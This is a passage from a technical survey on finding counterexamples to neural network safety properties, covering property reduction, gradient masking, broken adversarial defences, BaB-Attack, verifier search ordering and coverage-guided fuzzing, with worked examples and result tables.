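Most attack software expects a classifier and a correct class, but a safety property may concern angles, speeds or probabilities. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, convert such properties automatically. Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. It takes an image of 200 by 200 grey pixels and returns a steering angle *S* and a probability *P* that the drone is about to collide with something. The property is that for every possible image,

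if P ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ S ≤ 5°.

The conversion begins by negating the property, because the attack looks for violations. An image violates it if P ≤ 0.1 and the angle is outside the limits. Written as a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", this becomes

(P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5°) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5°).

Each alternative becomes a separate attack problem, and a success on any of them refutes the property. For an ordinary classifier, the alternatives are the rival classes, so this means attacking one target class at a time.

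A layer added in front of the network, called the prefix, rescales the inputs. The attack works with numbers z_i between 0 and 1, which the prefix converts to x_i = l_i + (u_i − l_i) z_i. For a speed between 100 and 300 metres per second, z_i = 0.5 becomes 200. The attack can therefore use one step size for inputs with different units. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so its prefix changes nothing.

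Two layers added at the end, the suffix, measure how far an input is from being a violation. For the alternative with S > 5°, they compute

v = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S).

An image with P = 0.3 and S = 2° gives v = 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. If the attack pushes the angle to 8° but leaves P at 0.3, v falls to 0.2. It reaches 0 only when P also falls to 0.1 or below, and the image is then a counterexample. The suffix has a second output that is always 0, so the whole network is now a classifier that predicts "no violation" as long as v is larger than 0. An angle of exactly 5° is allowed but would also make the second term zero, so Shriver and colleagues replace 5 with the next larger 32-bit floating-point number, about 5.0000005.

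They prove that the original property holds if and only if all the converted ones do. Since *v* can't fall below zero, a violation is always a tie between the suffix's two outputs, and attack code that requires the second output to be strictly larger will never report one. The DLR loss doesn't work because it needs at least three scores. The two terms of *v* are in different units, so a gap of 3 degrees outweighs a gap of 0.2 in probability, although the second may be harder to close. Multiplying either term by a positive constant leaves the violations unchanged and can balance the search.

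The method can fully express 16 of 17 sets of test problems from earlier work. The exception concerns how a cruise controller behaves over time. *Property Reduction*, in the documentation of the related tool DNNV, describes the same conversion for use with verifiers. Researchers also still use this conversion for attacks, for example in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

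### Verifiers against falsifiers in 2021

Shriver and colleagues compared four verifiers with five attacks and TensorFuzz, a tool that changes inputs at random and checks the outputs, giving each run up to an hour. On 100 problems about two networks that steer a car from camera images, the verifiers found 33 violations. One verifier found all 33 on the smaller network, and no verifier found any on the larger one, which has 82,669 neurons. The attacks and TensorFuzz together found 82 violations, including those 33. An iterated form of FGSM found 74 on its own, and PGD found 73. The verifiers could not handle the structure of another network, DroNet, but PGD found a violation of each of ten DroNet properties much like the one above.

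The difference was much smaller on small networks. On the 37 aircraft collision-avoidance problems not already known to be true, the falsifiers found 3 violations that the verifiers did not. The verifiers were also often faster.

On the collision-avoidance networks, which have 5 inputs, random fuzzing did better than any attack, but it found nothing on the driving networks, which have 30,000. A rough calculation suggests that the number of inputs explains the difference. If the margin is nearly linear and each of *n* inputs can shift it by *c*, a gradient attack pushes all the shifts in the same direction and moves the margin by *nc*. Random changes partly cancel and typically move it by only about √n · c. The gradient attack's advantage is therefore a factor of √n, about 2 for 5 inputs and 173 for 30,000.

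These verifiers are now badly out of date. The 2026 competition winner decided every collision-avoidance case, so the 3 extra violations are weak evidence about current tools. The result for large networks is probably more relevant today, since image networks are still the hardest for verifiers.

### Why gradient attacks miss counterexamples

A gradient attack moves by following the slope of the margin. In a ReLU network, units that are switched off contribute nothing to the gradient. Where the remaining terms cancel, as they do outside the narrow dip in the previous section, the margin is flat and the attack never moves. Even where there is a slope, following it may lead to a local minimum.

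A very small set of violations is hard to hit, but a gradient attack's success depends more on how many starting points lead to the set than on its size. In the one-input classifier above, the violations fill 8 per cent of the region, but 29 per cent of starting points lead to them. Standard attacks miss the counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues because hardly any starting points lead to them.

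The difficulty of finding a violation also varies greatly between similar networks. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) tested one property on a family of collision-avoidance networks with a guided search that uses no gradients. The search needed 36 samples for one network and 69,740 for another, where it still failed in 4 of 100 runs.

The gradient can also be misleading or useless although counterexamples are plentiful. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace it to three causes and give a remedy for each:

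- An operation such as rounding has no useful slope. The attacker runs the real network forwards but puts a smooth substitute in place of that operation when computing the gradient.
- A network that adds random noise gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages over many runs.
- In a very long chain of operations the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

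A deployed system that rounds its sensor readings has the rounding problem even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. It is likely if a single step beats many small ones, if an attack without gradients beats one with them, or if random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient attack missed. It is also likely if a larger region doesn't raise the success rate, or if an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the last sign in networks that read ballot papers. An attack that can change every pixel completely should always be able to succeed, but one network kept 16 per cent accuracy against such an attack.

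A network can mask its gradients without showing these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every kind of masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in networks whose operations all have well-defined gradients.

### Defences that looked robust until a stronger attack came

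The best evidence of how misleading a failed attack can be comes from networks designed to resist attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and by more than 10 percentage points for over a fifth. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64 per cent to zero. Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that more than thirty published defences had failed under later analysis.

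AutoAttack can also be much too weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a network that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The table shows the network's remaining accuracy on 100 test images as they improved their attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
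|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, run on a simplified copy of the network | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from the simplified copy, which combines the layers with a plain average. The real network's rule for combining them masked the gradient. Counterexamples found on the copy usually worked on the real network too.

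A simple test would have shown that the defence's original attack missed many counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have a counterexample nearby, and the original attack found only 60 per cent of them. Their own first attack also had an error. It ran in several stages and measured the permitted change from the end of the previous stage, so the total change could be ten times too large. They now save each counterexample to a file and check it with a separate program.

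Attack results aren't always this misleading. For the photograph classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on PGD's counterexamples, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy under attack only from 47.0 to 44.0 per cent. One digit classifier trained for provable robustness has a proved accuracy under attack of at least 93.32 per cent, and AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96 per cent. AutoAttack can therefore have missed counterexamples on at most 0.64 per cent of the test images. That network is an unusually favourable case, since most networks in use are trained neither on counterexamples nor for provable robustness.

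So far, breaking an unusual network has required an expert to adapt the attack to it, but AI agents can now do part of this work. The final 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents broke 87 per cent of defences rewritten as exercises and 37 per cent of those in researchers' original code. Today's best agents would probably do better, since the test used older models, including Claude Opus 4.

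### How current attacks compare

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard test for RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. Some researchers now run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, which was ineffective against the networks tested, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are only about half a percentage point higher than those in the public ranking.

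Changing how the attack stays inside the region may help more than adding steps. The Frank-Wolfe method uses the gradient to choose a corner of the box and moves part of the way towards it, so it never leaves the box and needs no projection. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), it lowered accuracy more than plain PGD did on all three types of network and both sets of images. The comparison did not include APGD.

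The broadest comparison, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), gave 102 attacks the same computing budget on nine networks. The four that did consistently best were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. Two of these suit regions other than boxes, since σ-zero changes as few pixels as possible and DDN keeps the straight-line distance small.

In tests by Cinà and colleagues, the software mattered as much as the attack method. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks together. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 per cent in one library and 26 per cent in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Before attacking the undecided cases, an engineer can catch such a weakness by running the attack on cases that the verifier has already refuted, where a counterexample certainly exists.

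## Searching with the help of the unfinished proof

Gradient attacks do not use what the verifier has already computed. When a branch-and-bound verifier runs out of time, it has a lower bound on the margin for every open subproblem, and these bounds can help decide where to search first. If the bound is −0.01, the verifier almost proved the property there, while a bound of −12 means either the calculation was very loose or the subproblem contains a violation.

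Bounding also gives inputs to try, such as the point where the margin under the triangle relaxation is lowest. In the narrow dip from the section on handovers, that point is a real counterexample. In the two-unit network from the first section, the point is x = 0, where the relaxed margin is −0.15 but the true margin is 0.1. Researchers call such a point a spurious counterexample.

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) present BaB-Attack, which uses both the bounds and the points to look for counterexamples that gradient attacks have missed. Other researchers have instead changed the order in which the verifier itself works through its subproblems.

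### Searching on/off patterns

BaB-Attack searches over patterns of hidden units instead of over inputs. A pattern is a list of ones and zeros that records which of the *N* units are on. The network is linear over the inputs in the region that share a pattern, so a linear-programming solver can compute the exact lowest margin among them.

The narrow dip shows why this helps. Its three units allow eight patterns, but only 000, 100, 110 and 111 occur, in that order from left to right. The pattern 100 covers the inputs from 0.5 to 0.501, where the margin is 1 − 1100(x − 0.5). A linear solver immediately finds the lowest margin on this piece, −0.1, at x = 0.501. PGD gets there from only about one random starting point in 500. The piece's narrowness and flat surroundings don't affect the solver.

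The number of patterns makes the search hard, since even small image classifiers have thousands of units. General solvers for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, can search all the patterns and would find the lowest margin given unlimited time, but they are often several orders of magnitude slower than gradient attacks. They run mostly on CPUs and don't exploit the problem's neural network structure. BaB-Attack therefore uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to pick promising patterns on a GPU and leaves only small subproblems to a general solver.

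The search begins by collecting near-misses, which are inputs with a small but still positive margin. PGD with the diversified starting points of Tashiro and colleagues finds the first ones. Later steps add more, including points that α,β-CROWN produces while computing bounds. The search keeps a pool of the near-misses with the lowest margins, provided their patterns differ.

A beam search, which explores a tree level by level but keeps only some of the branches, then looks for promising subproblems. It takes eight hidden units and forms all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of on and off. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound LB_i for each of these subproblems, and the attack draws *K* of them at random, without replacement, with probabilities

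p_i = exp(−T · LB_i) / Σ_j exp(−T · LB_j).

The search draws only from subproblems with a negative bound, since the verifier has already closed the others. *T* is 0.1. Suppose four subproblems have bounds of −12, −4, −1 and 0.5. The first three have weights of e^1.2 = 3.32, e^0.4 = 1.49 and e^0.1 = 1.11, so their probabilities on the first draw are 56, 25 and 19 per cent. The search favours subproblems with very negative bounds but often tries others, which is sensible because a very negative bound may just be loose.

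The search then splits each selected subproblem on eight more units, so it goes eight levels deeper in every round. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide but shallow tree. A verifier has to rule out violations in every branch, but an attack needs to find only one, so it can abandon most branches and go deep in a few. It then cannot prove the property unless it returns to the branches it skipped.

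Before the beam search has fixed all the units, BaB-Attack passes the selected subproblems to a mixed-integer solver, with a limit of between 30 seconds and 6 minutes each, depending on the network. It shrinks these problems further by fixing units that have the same state in most near-misses. If the pool holds *M* near-misses and s_im is the state of unit *i* in near-miss *m*, the size of the majority is

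c(i) = |Σ_m s_im − M/2| / M + 1/2.

A unit that is on in nine of ten near-misses scores 0.9, as does one that is off in nine of ten. The attack fixes every unit whose score reaches a threshold. In the experiments the threshold was 1, so the attack fixed only units that had the same state in every near-miss. Fixing units makes the problem much smaller, but the solver will miss any counterexample in which a fixed unit has the other state.

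A local search runs at the same time on CPUs. It takes a near-miss with a very low margin and keeps its pattern, except for the units whose states differ across the pool. A mixed-integer solver searches all states of those free units for the lowest margin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from the near-misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already pushed their margins as low as it could. But the solver can move to another linear piece even if the margin rises on the way there. If it finds no counterexample, its best point joins the pool and may become the start of another local search.

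### Counterexamples that other attacks had missed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack only on hard cases, where three attacks had found no counterexample and α,β-CROWN could not prove that none existed. They drew these cases from 10,000 test images for each of eight image classifiers. The attacks were AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 500 random restarts of 1,000 steps. Two of the classifiers, both trained for provable robustness, had one hard case between them, while the other six had 3,200. BaB-Attack and a general mixed-integer solver each got up to an hour per case.

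| Network | Hard cases | Refuted by BaB-Attack | Refuted by general solver | Average time per refutation, BaB-Attack (s) | Average time per refutation, general solver (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, digits | 47 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 66 |
| B, digits | 616 | 32 | 20 | 167 | 2,210 |
| C, photographs | 151 | 3 | 3 | 55 | 989 |
| D, photographs | 265 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 867 |
| E, photographs | 914 | 6 | 3 | 108 | 1,852 |
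| F, photographs | 1,207 | 26 | 9 | 66 | 938 |
| All | 3,200 | 88 | 56 | | |

BaB-Attack refuted 88 hard cases, or just under 3 per cent. The share varied from 43 per cent for network A to 0.4 per cent for network D, so the success rate on one network does not reliably predict the rate on another. The 88 refutations are clear evidence that half a million PGD steps can miss a counterexample in a small but ordinary classifier. A later section discusses the harder question of what they imply for the other 3,112 cases.

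Six further attacks on the same 3,200 cases did much worse. The best of them, Square Attack with more queries than usual, refuted seven. These attacks ran for at most 12 seconds per case, far less than BaB-Attack, though PGD had already searched each case extensively. On the four networks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues plotted, BaB-Attack usually reached a lower margin than AutoAttack or either version of PGD in the cases where no method found a counterexample.

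They also switched off parts of the method on both digit networks to see which parts mattered. For network A, they used only the 20 cases that the full method had refuted.

| Version | Network A, of 20 | Network B, of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search choosing at random | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| The same, fixing units on which near-misses agree | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and local search | 20 | 31 |
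| All parts together | 20 | 32 |

On network A, the verifier's bounds doubled the number of refutations. On network B, they added only two, while adding the local search to the guided beam search raised the count from 6 to 31. Near-misses therefore seem at least as useful as bounds, and ordinary attacks can supply most of them. However, no version ran the local search alone. It might do nearly as well without the beam search, which would make the attack much simpler to build.

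BaB-Attack uses a GPU and eight CPU cores and takes minutes, while a gradient attack takes seconds. If all 3,112 failed searches had run for the full hour, they would have taken 130 days on one machine. With a ten-minute limit, they would have taken at most 22 days. The 88 successful searches took 99 seconds on average, so at most 14 of them can have lasted ten minutes or more, and the attack would still have found at least 74 of the 88 counterexamples.

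BaB-Attack also works only on small or medium-sized networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues intend it for networks that a verifier can handle and whose robustness somebody needs to know precisely, and they exclude large vision models. The method also needs units that are either on or off. α,β-CROWN no longer has this restriction, because Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended its branch and bound to smooth activation functions and to the multiplications inside vision transformers. A smooth unit has no on/off state, so BaB-Attack would need a new kind of pattern to work on networks with such units.

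These figures date from 2022. Newer verifiers have since proved some such hard cases and refuted others. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 hard cases from the six-classifier run described in the first section. A repeat of the experiment today would probably start with fewer than 3,200 hard cases, and BaB-Attack might refute a larger or smaller share of them.

A more recent program guides its attack with less computation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for the input features on which a network's answer depends. If a short PGD attack fails, the program runs 128 more in parallel within a smaller part of the region, some starting at its two extreme corners and the others at random points. The program also stores the subproblems of each branch-and-bound run as a list of splits. After certain timeouts, it reuses the preceding run's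 list to avoid repeating those splits.

### Verifiers that look for violations first

A verifier can use the same bounds to find counterexamples sooner, without giving up the proof, just by changing the order in which it handles its subproblems. A single violation ends the run, so it makes sense to start where one is most likely. If the property is true, the verifier must close every subproblem anyway, so the order should make little difference.

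For a classifier, the simplest subproblems are the rival classes. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, first compute a range for each class's score over the whole region. If the correct class *r* scores at least l_r and a rival *s* at most u_s, the affinity between them is

A(s, r) = u_s − l_r.

If a rival's affinity is negative, it can never outscore the correct class, and the verifier skips it. The verifier checks the others in descending order of affinity. In one of their examples, the correct class scores between 1 and 14, and three rivals score between 4 and 24, between −11 and 0, and between −4 and 8. The affinities are 23, −1 and 7, so the verifier checks the first rival, then the third, and skips the second.

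Affinity takes the size of the region into account, unlike a ranking by the scores on the original image. For one picture of a 7, the top rival by score is 3. The top rival by affinity is also 3 at a radius of 5, but it is 9 at a radius of 7. Ranking by affinity could also help a gradient attack choose its target classes.

Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on 100 handwritten digits. Skipping impossible rivals saved far more time than sorting the others, and made the verifier DeepZ up to 218 times faster on convolutional networks. Neurify already skipped such rivals, so its speed-up of at most 4.55 times came from sorting alone. At large radii the method saved almost no time, because the ranges became so wide that hardly any rival was impossible.

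Two later tools rank the subproblems inside branch and bound. They are ABONN, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Oliva, from Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both give an open subproblem the score

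λ · depth / N + (1 − λ) · p / p_min,

where depth is the number of units fixed so far, *N* is the number of hidden units, *p* is the subproblem's lower bound and p_min is the lowest bound. The weight λ is 0.5. A very negative bound raises the score because it may reflect a violation. Depth raises it because a deeper subproblem has fewer relaxed units, so looseness is a less likely explanation for a negative bound.

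At these settings the bound matters much more than the depth, which decides the order only when two bounds are nearly equal. With 512 hidden units and a lowest bound of −2.5, a subproblem at depth 4 with a bound of −2 scores 0.004 + 0.4 = 0.404, while one at depth 10 with a bound of −1 scores 0.010 + 0.2 = 0.210.

The simplest version of Oliva always splits the subproblem with the highest score. This can waste time on a branch without violations if a loose bound gives that branch a high score. A second version therefore uses an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method whose choices are nearly random at first and gradually become less so. At each fork it picks a branch at random with probability exp(−g/T), where *g* is the gap between the two scores, and otherwise takes the branch with the higher score. *T* starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent per step. With a gap of 0.2, the probability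 of a random pick is 82 per cent at first and 2 per cent after 300 steps.

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which favours high scores but also gives neglected branches a turn. At each fork it adds a bonus to the score of each branch,

0.2 · √(2 ln n / n_b),

where *n* is the number of subproblems examined below the fork and n_b the number in that branch. Suppose a fork has 100 subproblems below it. One branch has a score of 0.40 and 90 subproblems, and the other has a score of 0.30 and 9. The bonuses are 0.06 and 0.20, so the weaker branch is next.

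The table shows how many problems each method solved within 1,000 seconds. The figures for Oliva are for its simplest version.

| Test set | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | Ranked search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, digits | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, photographs | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, digits | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 |
| Oliva, photographs | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 |

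Ranking made almost no difference on digits but more than tripled the number of problems solved on photographs. Most of the gain came from false properties, as expected. Oliva was about as fast as plain branch and bound on true properties. Its median speed-up over all problems was 2.2-fold, though it was about 50 times slower on one problem.

These results probably overstate what a current verifier would gain. Both teams ran every tool on an eight-core CPU, while α,β-CROWN performs best on a GPU. Their plain branch and bound handles subproblems in the order they arrive. If verifiers usually take the worst bound first, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues report, they already use nearly the same order as the simplest version of Oliva. Neither paper describes removing the problems that an ordinary attack can refute, so PGD might have found many of the extra counterexamples in seconds. It is unknown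 how much ranking helps on problems where such an attack has failed.

Bounds can also mislead a search. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks that provably have the property but have loose bounds. In one construction, each rival's score is a convex function of the input. Such a function always reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so checking the corners proves the property. But many units switch on or off very close to the original input, which makes standard relaxations loose. On such a network, a search that follows the most negative bounds would spend all its time on subproblems that contain no counterexample.

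### Alternating between search and proof

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, an older tool that also passes information the other way, from the failed search to the proof. Charon first runs a PGD attack on the whole input region. If the lowest margin the attack finds is still positive, Charon encloses all possible outputs in a simple shape and checks whether the property holds throughout that shape. If it doesn't, Charon splits the input region in two and repeats both steps on each part.

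The point where the attack ended helps choose the shape and the cut. A low margin there suggests that a proof will need a tighter shape, which takes longer to compute. The cut can go through the middle of the region, the attack's end point or somewhere between them. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule for these choices on 12 collision-avoidance problems. The rule uses four numbers, including the margin at the end point and that point's distance from the centre.

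Of 585 problems with fully connected image classifiers, Charon refuted 123, the verifier Reluplex refuted one, and ReluVal refuted none. Unlike most current verifiers, Reluplex and ReluVal did not run a gradient attack, so Charon's lead would be much smaller today. Charon's guarantee is still of interest because it concerns the cases where neither search nor proof succeeds.

As described so far, Charon might never stop. If the property is false, the attack can fail on smaller and smaller regions around the violation, and no proof can succeed there. Anderson and colleagues solve this by accepting any point with a margin of at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. They call such a point a δ-counterexample and prove that Charon then always stops with either a proof or a δ-counterexample. This guarantee is known as δ-completeness.

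The proof assumes that the region is bounded and that every cut reduces its diameter, the greatest distance between two of its points, by at least a fixed factor. It also assumes that the shape around the outputs has a diameter of at most *c* times that of the input region, for some constant *c*. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it varies by at most √2 · c · D within the shape if the input region has diameter *D*. Once cutting has made this bound smaller than δ, either the attack returns a point with a margin of at most δ, or the margin at its end point is above δ and therefore positive throughout the shape, which proves the property. Even a weak attack is enough, because the argument holds for any point in such a small region.

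For images, the guarantee is mostly theoretical. If all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can vary equally, cutting one pixel's range in half shrinks the diameter by only about 0.05 per cent. Halving the diameter requires cutting every pixel's range in half, which can produce up to 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, compared with 32 for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs.

A δ-counterexample also may not be an actual counterexample. The two-unit network in the first section satisfies the property with a margin of at least 0.1. With δ = 0.2, Charon could return x = 0 as a near-violation and stop, although it could have proved the property with a smaller δ. An engineer should compute the margin at the returned point. If it is positive, the case is still undecided, and the engineer can run Charon again with a smaller δ or use the point as a near-miss for the local search in BaB-Attack.

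## Coverage-guided testing of the unverified part

Coverage-guided testing looks for varied behavior, unlike the searches described so far, which try to lower the margin. It keeps an input if that input makes the system do something no earlier test has done. Software engineers use it on ordinary programs, which rarely have a margin to lower. It needs no gradient, so it can also test a network together with the code around it.

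Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, describes the basic loop:

1. Pick a stored input, called a seed.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the system on the changed input.
4. If the run reaches something new, such as a line of code that no test has executed before, store the changed input as another seed.
5. Repeat.

A program that works this way is a greybox fuzzer. A blackbox fuzzer skips step 4 and changes the same seeds throughout.

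Suppose a program compares the three bytes of its input with fixed values, one after another, and crashes if all three match. A random input matches with a probability of 1 in 256³, or about 1 in 17 million. A greybox fuzzer that sets one random byte to a random value in each run needs 3 × 256 = 768 runs on average to get the first byte right. The program then reaches a new line, so the fuzzer saves the input as a seed. The other two bytes take about 768 runs each, so the fuzzer finds the crash after roughly 2,300 runs if it always works from the newest seed.

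### Steering tests to unverified executions

After a partial proof, many of the tests that such a tool generates repeat executions that the verifier has already proved safe. Residual programs remove these executions, but they also remove any error that the proof missed because of a false assumption. In *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2016) write the assumptions into the program so that testing can still find such errors.

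One example is a method that adds a deposit of between 1 and 50,000 to an account balance and sends any other amount for review. An assertion at the end checks that the balance has not fallen. Clousot, a program analyser from Microsoft, proves the assertion but ignores overflow. If the balance is close to the largest integer the computer can store, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the assertion fails.

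One annotation records Clousot's assumption, named *a*, that the addition does not overflow. Another annotation marks the assertion as verified provided that *a* holds. When the program runs, *a* starts as true and becomes false if the addition overflows.

Christakis and colleagues then work backwards from the assertions and insert checks that stop a test as soon as every assertion ahead of it is certain to hold. A test with a deposit of 0 stops at the first branch, before the review code runs, and one with a deposit that would not cause an overflow stops just before the addition. The only remaining test reveals the error. Without the checks, the test generator would try six paths through the method, plus all the paths through the two methods that it calls.

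A second kind of check changes only the order of the tests, so that the generator starts with inputs for which none of the assertions ahead has a valid proof.

Christakis and colleagues generated tests with Pex, which uses dynamic symbolic execution, also called concolic testing. Pex runs the program on an actual input, records the condition at each branch, and uses a solver to find an input that takes a different branch. They ran it on 101 C# methods, with at most 30 runs per method.

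| Checks added | Tests repeating proved executions | Other tests that passed | Other tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 301 | 191 | 145 |
| Stopping | 177 | 192 | 146 |
| Ordering | 300 | 205 | 152 |
| Both | 175 | 210 | 150 |

With both kinds of check, Pex generated 16 per cent fewer tests, and 7 per cent more of them covered unverified executions. The number of failing tests rose only slightly, and a method that fails in isolation may never receive the failing inputs in the full program. The clearest benefit was speed. On 72 methods where every version produced the same number of useful tests, testing took 100 seconds instead of 210. These times exclude running Clousot, which averaged 1.9 seconds per method, or about 137 seconds for 72 methods. The checks therefore save time only if someone was going to run the analyser anyway, as in the pipelines discussed here.

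In *Conditional Testing*, Beyer and Lemberger (2019) instead pass information between test generators. Each generator receives a list of the branches that earlier tests have covered and works on a version of the program without the parts that lead only to those branches. If one branch runs only on the input 161, a random tester quickly covers the ordinary branch, and a slower tool with a solver then works on the remaining one. They ran such combinations on 1,720 C programs. For ten selected programs, passing on the list raised branch coverage by 1 to 5 percentage points. For another ten, adding a verifier that searches for inputs to reach the remaining branches raised coverage from about 6 to 62 per cent. They chose these programs to show what is possible, so the average gain is probably much smaller.

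For a neural network, the verifier's list of open subproblems can do the same job. A fuzzer can check which subproblem a test falls in and skip storing the test as a seed if that subproblem is closed. This saves less than it does in ordinary software. The fuzzer has to run the network to get a test's on/off pattern, so it can't stop the test early.

The label on each assumption should also include how much rounding error the proof allows, as in "proved if rounding moves the margin by less than 0.01", where 0.01 is the verifier's lower bound on the margin. The fuzzer can then concentrate on subproblems where that bound is barely positive. A label such as "proved if the arithmetic is exact" would be of little use, because nearly every operation in a network rounds and the fuzzer would have to treat the whole region as unverified.

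### What "covered" can mean for a network

Counting lines of code says almost nothing about a typical classifier, since every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of hidden and output units whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test:

coverage = (units with output above t on at least one test) / (all units).

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the same network has coverage of 4/6 with a threshold of 0 and 1/6 with a threshold of 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7 per cent of the units in one *DeepXplore* network and 83.6 per cent in another.

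Later criteria are finer. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen. One divides each unit's output range into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Others check for outputs outside the usual range, or measure how far a test's activations are from those of the training data. Some criteria take too much computation for large networks. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists one whose computation grows with the square of both the number of units and the number of tests. For the 82,669-neuron driving network mentioned earlier, that means about 7 billion pairs of units for every pair of tests.

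TensorFuzz, the fuzzer in the 2021 comparison of verifiers and falsifiers, treats a layer's activations as a single point and stores an input if that point is far enough from all earlier ones. DeepHunter (2019) changes images in ways meant to keep their content recognisable and lets the user choose the coverage criterion.

Researchers have also adapted concolic testing to networks, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. The tool runs the network on an input, picks a unit that no test has switched on, and uses a solver to find a similar input that switches it on. This can work well, as in the narrow dip from the section on handovers, where the three units switch on at x = 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502 and the margin is lowest at 0.501. If the tool starts from x = 0.2, the solver's nearest input for the first unit is just above 0.5. Its nearest input for the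 second is just above 0.501, where the margin is almost −0.1, so that input is a counterexample. But if the tool starts from x = 0.8, all three units are already on, so it has nothing left to cover and stops without finding a counterexample.

Coverage goals for an undecided region should differ from those for a whole test set. The verifier's bounds often show that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the region, and such units shouldn't count towards coverage because no test there can switch them. The fuzzer can then aim to turn each remaining unit both on and off, reach every section of its range between the verifier's bounds, or run at least one test in every open subproblem. Some of these goals may be impossible, since loose bounds can make a unit's sign look uncertain when it is not. A campaign that stops at 90 per cent coverage may therefore have covered everything reachable, but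 the coverage figure alone can't show whether it has.

Even full coverage doesn't exclude a violation. In the narrow dip example, the single test x = 0.8 gives 100 per cent neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. A much stricter criterion requires a test for each of the four on/off patterns that occur. The tests 0.2, 0.5003, 0.5017 and 0.8 meet this criterion, with margins of 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 1, but all miss the violations between 0.500909 and 0.501091. One test per pattern isn't enough because the margin still varies within a pattern. To rule out a violation, a solver has to find the lowest margin in every pattern, which amounts to verification.

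### Neuron coverage as a guide to defects

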